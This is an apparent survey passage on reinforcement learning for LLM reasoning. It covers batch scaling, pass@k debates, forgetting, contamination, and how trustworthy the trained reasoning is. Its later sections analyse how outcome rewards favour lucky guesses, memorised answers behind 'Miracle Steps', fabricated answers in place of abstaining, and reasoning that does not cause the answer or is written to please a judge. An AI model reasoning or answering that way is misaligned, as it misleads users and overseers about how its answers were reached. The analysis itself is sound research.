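Larger batches need not slow learning per sample if the learning rate also increases. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and a learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size. Accuracy plotted against the total number of responses followed nearly the same curve for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts per update, but departed from it at 2,048.

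When the batch was doubled from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy. It would have had to process responses 67% faster to get there in the same time. With the learning rate adjusted, larger batches cut the time to reach the target accuracy by up to 29% on the same hardware, because generating many responses at once is more efficient.

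The gradient's size helps locate the limit. While noise dominates the gradient, doubling the batch should multiply that size by about 0.71. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied it by 0.82, which suggests that further averaging was removing less noise.

ScaleRL's standard setup used a constant learning rate, which may explain part of the slow start with large batches. Li and colleagues' study covered only the early part of training, so it didn't test whether large batches raise the ceiling. *Two Clocks* (2026) also finds that models learn more slowly with larger batches, and proposes changing the batch size during the run to reduce the number of samples needed.

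### Prompts or rollouts?

*IsoCompute Playbook* divides the total number of rollouts into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of updates. The experiments used three models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. With 32 problems per update, small groups learned fastest at first but levelled off early, so the best group size grew with the budget. On the easier problems it stopped growing at about 512 rollouts, and even groups of 2,048 did no better. On the harder problems it levelled off at a smaller size.

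Larger groups helped on easy problems by making the policy more consistent at solving what it could already solve, and on hard problems by finding rare correct solutions.

Part of the benefit of more rollouts may come from the larger batch, because going from 8 to 512 rollouts on each of 32 problems also raises the batch size from 256 to 16,384. With the total batch size fixed, Cheng, Xie and colleagues recommend more problems per update for small budgets and more rollouts per problem for large ones. Li and colleagues saw similar curves when they halved the number of prompts and doubled the group size from 8 to 16. The ScaleRL study found little difference between group sizes from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size. A team can therefore choose the total batch size first and treat the split between problems and rollouts as a smaller adjustment, unless it can run hundreds of rollouts per problem.

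### When to stop, and when a difference is real

Researchers should pause a run if held-out accuracy falls over several evaluations, if drift and gradient size keep growing together, or if the share of overlong responses approaches 10%, although more are acceptable with larger batches. They should then return to a checkpoint from before the change and use the monitoring table to find the cause. Low entropy alone is not a reason to stop while held-out accuracy is still improving.

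For a healthy run, the forecast can show when more training stops being worthwhile. If the 100,000 GPU-hour run started from a pass rate of 0.35, the fitted curve gives a gain of only about 1.4 points over the last 50,000 GPU-hours. Whether that gain justifies the extra compute depends on the use, but it would be too small to show that one method beats another.

Runs of the same recipe differ because of random choices, such as problem order and the tokens sampled. Three independent ScaleRL runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of their centre, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. By that standard, batch sizes of 512 and 768 have indistinguishable ceilings, and a batch size of 2,048 has a higher one.

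Three runs of one recipe are too few to set a margin for other models and benchmarks, so each comparison needs its own repeated runs. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a gap of up to about 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. With three runs per method, that threshold falls to about 1.6 points, or somewhat more if the standard deviation is estimated from those runs. Clip-Cov's lead of 1.8 points over GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model would need several runs per method to be convincing, whereas KL-Cov's 6.4 points on the larger model would be much harder to explain by chance.

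## Testing whether the trained reasoning generalises

A gain that is too large to be chance can still be narrow. Suppose a run trains a policy on products of two-digit numbers, such as 17 × 24. Researchers need to test separately whether the policy does better on products outside the training set, such as 23 × 38, whether it gets better or worse at other subjects, such as chemistry, and whether it solves problems that the starting model could not solve at all, because a policy can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

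Most of the dispute over this kind of training is about problems that the starting model could not solve. "Could not" is hard to define because a language model assigns a nonzero probability to almost every possible response. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Pass@k also helps predict how well a starting model will train.

### Estimating pass@k

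If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The true $p$ is unknown, so an evaluation samples $n$ responses and counts the correct ones, $c$. The standard estimator, as given by Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, this chance is 56/252, so pass@5 is 0.78. Putting $c/n = 0.2$ into the first formula instead gives 0.67. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

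Because of that averaging, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Take a benchmark with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | about 1.0 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Training nearly triples pass@1 but halves pass@256, and the starting model is ahead from $k=7$ onward. The trained model is therefore better for someone who takes the first answer, but not for someone who samples 256 programs and keeps one that passes the tests.

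At large $k$, the score depends mostly on problems with success rates near $1/k$. If the success rate on problem B had fallen only to 0.001, its pass@256 would still have dropped from 99% to 23%, although its single-attempt accuracy would have changed by just 2 points.

### Base models overtake at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models had higher pass@$k$ at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256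 fell.

The base model solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's responses, although this check covered only two problems. The trained model still had lower coverage than the base model when its sampling temperature was raised to match the base model's entropy, so low entropy explained only part of the lost coverage.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ways of reasoning. They contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

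Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar pattern on easier problems. They took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards, judging by its most probable response. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so it could already solve these problems, though unreliably.

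### Objections to pass@k

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess evenly, but the chance of a lucky answer still grows with the number of attempts, $k$.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) responds to Yue and colleagues by reporting that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, while trained models reason more rigorously. It proposes CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a language-model judge also approves the chain of thought.

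Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by hand on GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample inspected by hand. Flawed solutions could still be frequent, because a problem needs only one valid solution to count as within reach.

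CoT-Pass@k cannot establish whether the trained reasoning generalises, because its judge misses errors. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer unchanged. The judge used in the original paper accepted 90% of the unaltered solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges also accepted altered solutions as often as unaltered ones.

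Code gives better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on code, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of the effect.

### Evidence for new ability

One reply is that most runs are too short. *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. Cheng and colleagues, whose scaling curves appeared in the previous section, say the gains are concentrated where the starting model did badly.

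Bansal and colleagues offer a second reply, inferring that fine-tuning narrows what the model explores. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-training checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This does not answer Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics runs also started from base models without fine-tuning. Those base models sometimes needed hundreds of samples to overtake the trained models, so a test that stops at 32 samples could miss the crossover.

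The third reply is that new ability can come from combining old skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used synthetic string functions as the skills. They report that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine functions it already knew. According to their abstract, this ability carried over to another task if the model already knew that task's basic skills, and next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

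Other experiments suggest that generalisation depends on what the model has already seen. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the previous answer. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts only if fine-tuning had included chains of two. Being able to do the individual parts was not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on separate mathematical skills was often above 69% after training, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

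In most such studies, nobody knows exactly what the base model was trained on. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pre-training a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules from a known distribution. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Training only on the model's own correct answers helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build effective new strategies from simple parts, though in a much simpler setting than natural language.

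The disagreement over whether training adds new ability is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the policy gets each right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the policy solves it 59% of the time. This could be called reweighting, because the starting model could already produce every step. It could also be called new ability, because the starting model would not have found the solution in any realistic number of samples. The practical question is how many samples it would have needed.

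### Coverage can rise or fall

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured pass@k with up to 1,024 samples per problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The base model rarely solved BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, maths | pass@1, maths and code | pass@1,024, base | pass@1,024, maths | pass@1,024, maths and code |
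|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark. At 1,024 samples, the base model scored higher than both trained models on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. Both trained models scored higher than the base model on AIME 2025 and BoxNet, and results on CodeContests were mixed.

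Several of these differences are small. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the base model leads by only one or two problems on AIME 2024 and trails by two or four on AIME 2025. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Scores at 1,024 samples on this benchmark therefore reflect how varied a model's answers are more than how well it reasons. The clearest change is on BoxNet, where training widened coverage.

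The same mathematics training had different effects on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. Its pass@1,024 fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025, where Qwen's had risen. On BoxNet, its pass@1,024 rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, so a change in pass@1 doesn't show whether coverage rose or fell.

Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies the Qwen model used on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question before mathematics training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 responses used. On one coding problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Absence from 16 responses is weak evidence that a strategy is new,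 since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time.

The mathematical model explains both rises and falls in coverage as shifts in probability between existing strategies. Coverage rises if training makes the strategies that solve rarely solved problems more likely, and falls if it makes them less likely. Because the model assumes a fixed set of strategies, it shows that coverage can rise without new ones, but it cannot show that training never creates any.

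### Other subjects, and comparison with fine-tuning

The same study tested whether mathematics training helped or harmed other abilities. For comparison, it fine-tuned both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The table gives scores in percent for the starting model, the fine-tuned model (SFT) and the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics (RL).

| Benchmark | Qwen, start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma, start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
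|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

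Fine-tuning did best on AIME, probably because the solutions came from a stronger model, but it lowered scores on other benchmarks far more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also lowered some scores, and the two models' scores often changed in opposite directions. On ToolUse, for example, Qwen lost 8 points and Gemma gained 9.

Some of the apparent forgetting may be due to the models not answering in the expected format. Both fine-tuned models scored 0 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements. A model that had only lost knowledge could still get about half right by guessing.

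*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using the same starting model and dataset. With Qwen2.5-7B, scores on MATH-500 were about the same, at 69.2% after fine-tuning and 71.4% after reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, fine-tuning lowered the score from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1%.

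Their results for Qwen3-4B-Base are harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning raised its CommonsenseQA score from 20.1% to 50.5%. The questions have five options, so the base model scored no better than chance, and much of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the methods differ. It trained models to answer factual questions without reasoning, and removed test questions about any fact in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.2% on the Natural Questions benchmark before training and 29.5% after fine-tuning on reference answers. It scored 36.7% after fine-tuning on its own correct answers and 46.4% after reinforcement learning. Using the model's own answers therefore helped, and reinforcement learning, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, helped more.

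On-policy data may also limit forgetting, because the policy learns from text it already tends to write, so its other behaviour is less likely to change. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues that identifies such data as a major reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that only fine-tuning lowered scores outside mathematics. It also fits the wider losses in Gemma, since a Qwen model had written the solutions used for fine-tuning.

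Fine-tuning can still give better coverage than reinforcement learning if the training data has enough varied solutions. When Bansal and colleagues used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, though few teams have that many good solutions to each problem.

### Which strategies carry over

A policy can learn a good method and then stop using it on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a string function and an output, and asked for two inputs that produce that output. They trained on 18 functions and tested on 6 others. A model could work backwards through the function, which they call derivation, or try whole strings one after another.

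On new functions with outputs of the usual length, accuracy was about 90% and the model used derivation in 85% of its responses. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the task required more inputs. On three harder kinds of test, the model used derivation in less than 50% of its responses. Accuracy was 6% on functions whose input and output had different lengths, and most failures came from the model trying strings until it reached the token limit.

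Pang and Wang then trained a new model on a set in which half the problems were functions with exactly one correct input. These problems looked less like the tests, since they had only one answer, but they made derivation more reliable. The new model was no better on problems of the usual kind, but on the harder tests it used derivation nearly twice as often and scored much higher. A held-out set from the training distribution would have shown no difference between the two models.

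The mix of easy and hard problems matters too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that a model relies too much on what it learned first, so reinforcement mostly improves what it can already do. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest during pre-training. GRPO training on common digits or an even mixture then reduced pass@k. Training on rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the model forgot the common ones. Pass@k did not fall when the network started from random weights.

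Language models showed a similar pattern. Mixed training mostly improved performance on easy problems. Training on hard problems added little to average accuracy but widened coverage the most, and long training on them made the models forget easy ones. The study by Yang and colleagues also supports training on hard examples. Facts that never appeared in 128 samples from the starting model made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone gave about 83% of the gain from training on all the data.

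This could explain part of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and *ProRL*. A model can already solve many familiar mathematics problems, so training can cause it to lose many solutions but gain few new ones. It has few solutions to lose on an unfamiliar task such as BoxNet.

### Contaminated benchmarks and misleading rewards

A model that saw a benchmark during pre-training may recall its answers. This contamination can raise the starting model's pass@k and make recall look like reasoning. It can also make better recall after training look like better reasoning. Many 2025 studies ran this risk because they tested Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, MATH and the 2024 AIME, which were all public before those models came out. The paper that introduced CoT-Pass@k acknowledges that its base model may have recalled some solutions.

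New problems reduce the risk only briefly. Taşaltı and colleagues note that copies of AIME problems appear in public datasets within days. For their cleanest test, they used a Turkish olympiad held in May 2026, after the release of every model they tested. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because the same fact or problem can appear in different words. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for test questions with similar meanings and used a language model to check whether they covered a fact from the training set.

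Du and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which even spurious rewards, which are a poor guide to correctness, raised accuracy by bringing out habits from pre-training. A random reward could do this through clipping, because the upper clip limit still lowers entropy, which concentrates the model on its most common answers. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems, but the model gives that answer only half the time. If it always gave that answer, its accuracy would rise to 60% without any information about which answers are right. A study that tested a new reward on one such model, without a random-reward run for comparison, could attribute a gain to the reward that had little to do with it.

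Accuracy can also rise because a model learns the required format. Du and colleagues measured strict accuracy, which required the prescribed tags, and lenient accuracy, which considered only the answer. After a short run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Over a further 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

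The token limit also affects comparisons, because a response that reaches the limit before finishing counts as wrong. In one test by Taşaltı and colleagues, raising the limit changed pass@64 by more than 50 points. If training changes the length of a model's solutions, its score can rise or fall because of the limit alone.

### Does the value model matter?

There is little evidence that a value model changes how well reasoning generalises. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms, then measured the gap between the base model's pass@256 and each trained model's pass@1 on 821 held-out problems. The gap ranged only from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO.

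Yang and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO on Natural Questions. Both scored 46.4% with Llama. With OLMo, PPO scored 37.1% and GRPO 36.9%, and with Qwen, PPO scored 32.5% and GRPO 34.1%. But these answers were short and involved no reasoning, so a value model had few intermediate steps to assess.

Results may well be similar at λ = 1, because the value model then supplies only a baseline. Bootstrapping could change them. TPPO's gains outside its training distribution suggest that a better value model can help generalisation, but BPCO overfit a small problem set, which shows that faster learning can reduce it. Neither result shows how coverage changes. A direct test would train the same starting model once with one of these newer recipes and once with a group average, then compare pass@256.

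### A test protocol

1. Compare the trained model with the exact checkpoint it started from. Use the same prompts, temperature and token limit, and report how many responses hit the limit. Score answers both strictly and leniently.

2. Test new problems of the same kind on a set written after the starting model's release. Remove any that closely resemble training problems, including rewordings.

3. Change one aspect of difficulty at a time. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, point out that studies often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. Keep separate tests for each, and check whether the policy's method changes along with its accuracy.

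4. Test other subjects, including instruction following and tool use. Check very low scores for unusable answers before calling them forgetting.

5. Run controls from the same starting model: one with random rewards, one that rewards only the format, and one that fine-tunes on the same problems. Repeat the main comparison on a second model family.

6. Split the change in accuracy into gains and losses. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, sort problems by whether the starting model solves them in one attempt, only within $K$ samples, or not at all. Suppose these groups contain 500, 300 and 200 problems. If the trained model solves 180 of the 300 and 10 of the 200 but loses 40 of the 500, the net gain is 150. Only 10 of the corrected problems were ones the starting model had never solved. Use each model's most probable response, so that random sampling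 does not add false gains and losses.

7. Plot pass@k from 1 to at least 256, with at least as many samples per problem as the largest $k$. Leave out multiple-choice questions, and check by hand the reasoning behind rare correct answers. For 100 problems and two models, 1,024 samples each come to 204,800 responses, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used for 400 updates.

8. To claim a new ability, find problems that the starting model fails in all 1,024 attempts, then sample it again on those problems. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts still allow a success rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so state the number of samples with the claim.

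9. Repeat training with several random seeds, and calculate uncertainty across problems as well as seeds.

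## Testing whether the trained reasoning can be relied on

A policy can pass most of the tests in the previous section with unreliable reasoning, because those tests, like the reward during training, mostly score final answers. Suppose a rollout on 17 × 24 gives 350 for 17 × 20 and 58 for 17 × 4. Both products are wrong, but they add up to 408, the correct answer, so the verifier returns 1. With a group average as the baseline, the update makes both mistakes more probable. Lucky guesses and tricks that fool the verifier earn the same reward.

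*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that the reward still favours sound reasoning on average. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average advantage of a sound response is its average reward minus the average over all responses:

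$$\alpha-\big[p_c\,\alpha+(1-p_c)\,\beta\big]=(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Sound responses have a positive average advantage whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. For example, if the share of sound responses $p_c$ is 0.25, and sound and flawed responses succeed at rates $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average advantage is 0.6 for sound responses and −0.2 for flawed ones.

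But $\beta$ is an average over every kind of flawed reasoning. A policy that has memorised the answer to a training problem can write a meaningless derivation and still give the correct answer every time. Its advantage is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is higher than the advantage for sound reasoning. The paper acknowledges that training can settle on a poor solution when the starting model's values of $p_c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unfavourable, and that in practice the model often needs fine-tuning first.

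### Right answers from wrong steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps using PPO, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. They gave the trained model 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem and counted a problem as solved only if at least one response had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The model scored 26.7%, which was 31.2 percentage points lower than when only the final answer had to be right.

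Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the reasoning, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.90. This is better evidence of reliability than there was for the judge used in CoT-Pass@k, which accepted altered solutions as often as intact ones.

Some of the flaws are coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, which the team calls Miracle Steps, the correct result appears with no derivation. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, wrote down the correct pair without explanation, checked it for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

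To find out where such results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Choosing 64 of the thousand possible AIME answers at random would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model memorised many answers during pre-training, though it could also be using cues in the question to narrow the range.

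Larger models made the same kinds of error. GPT-5 answered 29 of 32 questions correctly and o4-mini answered 25, but 4 of GPT-5's correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's relied on flawed reasoning. The team had picked these questions because all of the small model's correct answers to them relied on flawed reasoning, so the error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

Correct answers to hard problems are the most likely to come from flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning was worse on problems that the model had rarely solved at first, and it stayed poor on them throughout training. A low rate of sound reasoning would be enough to explain the worse grades on these problems. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 1% of the time and sound reasoning always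 does. Then about 1% of correct answers come from flawed reasoning if the model reasons soundly in half its attempts, but about half do if it reasons soundly in only 1% of them.

Training may also do little to help a model recognise its mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved arithmetic by changing the final output distribution, not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

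### Rewarding the steps

One remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which training on outcomes alone often produced "flaky" reasoning on maths word problems, while supervising each step substantially reduced the errors.

Mang and colleagues tried a version of this with rubrics. Gemini wrote a list of requirements for each problem, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model used the list to score each solution from 0 to 10. They repeated the PPO run with this score in place of the outcome reward and changed nothing else. The share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The table shows the number of flaws found in correct answers from the two models.

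| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result with no derivation (Miracle Step) | 175 | 50 |
| Step taken without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last kind became more common, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. Of the solutions that the reward model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were unsound, so the policy can be rewarded fully for a flawed argument. Because Gemini supplied both the rubrics and the scores used to train the reward model, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a stronger model as teacher.

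Better credit assignment does not ensure sound reasoning, because a value model predicts only the outcome reward. Suppose a policy computes 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and writes 58 for 17 × 4 half the time and the correct 68 a quarter of the time. After a correct 340 for 17 × 20, its chance of reaching the right answer, 408, is 0.25. After a wrong 350, the chance is 0.5, because 350 + 58 is also 408. Exact advantages would therefore favour 350 over 340. After 350, they would give the wrong 58 an advantage of 0.5 and the correct 68 an advantage of −0.5.

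An error usually lowers the chance of success, so training with an accurate value model discourages it even if the response goes on to reach the correct answer. Training with a group-average baseline reinforces the error along with every other step in that response. But a Miracle Step, an unjustified jump to the correct answer, can raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 1, which gives it an advantage of 0.9, the largest in the response. More accurate credit assignment makes the policy better at earning the reward, so it makes the reasoning sounder only to the extent that sound reasoning earns more reward.

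### Guessing and stated confidence

When a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know." If the policy's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.05 for guessing and 0 for abstaining. If seven rollouts in a group of eight reply "I don't know" and one guesses correctly by luck, the guess gets an advantage of 0.875 and each honest reply gets −0.125. On a factual question, the guess might be an invented date or name.

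Subtracting a penalty $c$ for wrong answers changes the incentive. Answering then earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so it beats abstaining only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. If a policy never abstains in its rollouts, the penalty can't train it to do so, so it may first need some fine-tuning on examples of abstention.

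Another option is to ask for a confidence $q$ with every answer and reward

$$R = y-(y-q)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. The average reward at that point is $p^2$, so the policy still gains by getting more answers right. At a 30% chance, honest confidence earns 0.09, while claiming certainty earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

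A model is *calibrated* if answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose a policy solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it claims 50% confidence on all of them, it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. The squared error $(y-q)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and $q$ is the claimed confidence, averages 0.25 for this policy. It would average 0.09 if the policy claimed 90% on the first half and 10% on the second.

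Agreement among a model's samples is a poor substitute for stated confidence after this kind of training. Suppose that, on a set of similar problems, the policy's first-choice answer is right 60% of the time, its second choice 30% and its third 10%. Sampling the answers in those proportions gives an average reward of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Always giving the first choice gives 0.6, so the reward pushes the policy towards giving the same answer every time. Its samples would then agree completely, even though 40% of its answers would be wrong.

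These calculations give the direction of the incentive, but how far a particular run follows it has to be measured on the finished model.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A sound and confident solution may still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short after each token and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, their measure of causal importance is

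$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\operatorname{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. The score is near zero if the answer is as probable before the reasoning as after it.

For their second measure, sufficiency, they delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

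Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of them, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, for example, the reasoning came to include concrete slopes and line equations that led to the answer. On matrix manipulation, accuracy could rise while the reasoning was reduced to a vague plan.

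This is probably because the model didn't need to reason in writing to solve many of these puzzles. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much as one trained to reason in writing. On an easy task, low causal importance is therefore less worrying than it sounds, and written reasoning should be better evidence on problems that the model can't solve without it. Low sufficiency is also ambiguous, because a reader who can't see the question will fail if the reasoning never restates the question's numbers, even when it includes every step.

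Two remedies raised both measures. One was fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, and the measures then kept rising during reinforcement learning. The other was adding the two measures to the reward, which required no expert examples and matched the accuracy of ordinary training. But rewarding reasoning for its appearance can make it weaker evidence, because a policy can learn to write what a judge approves of without changing how it gets its answers.

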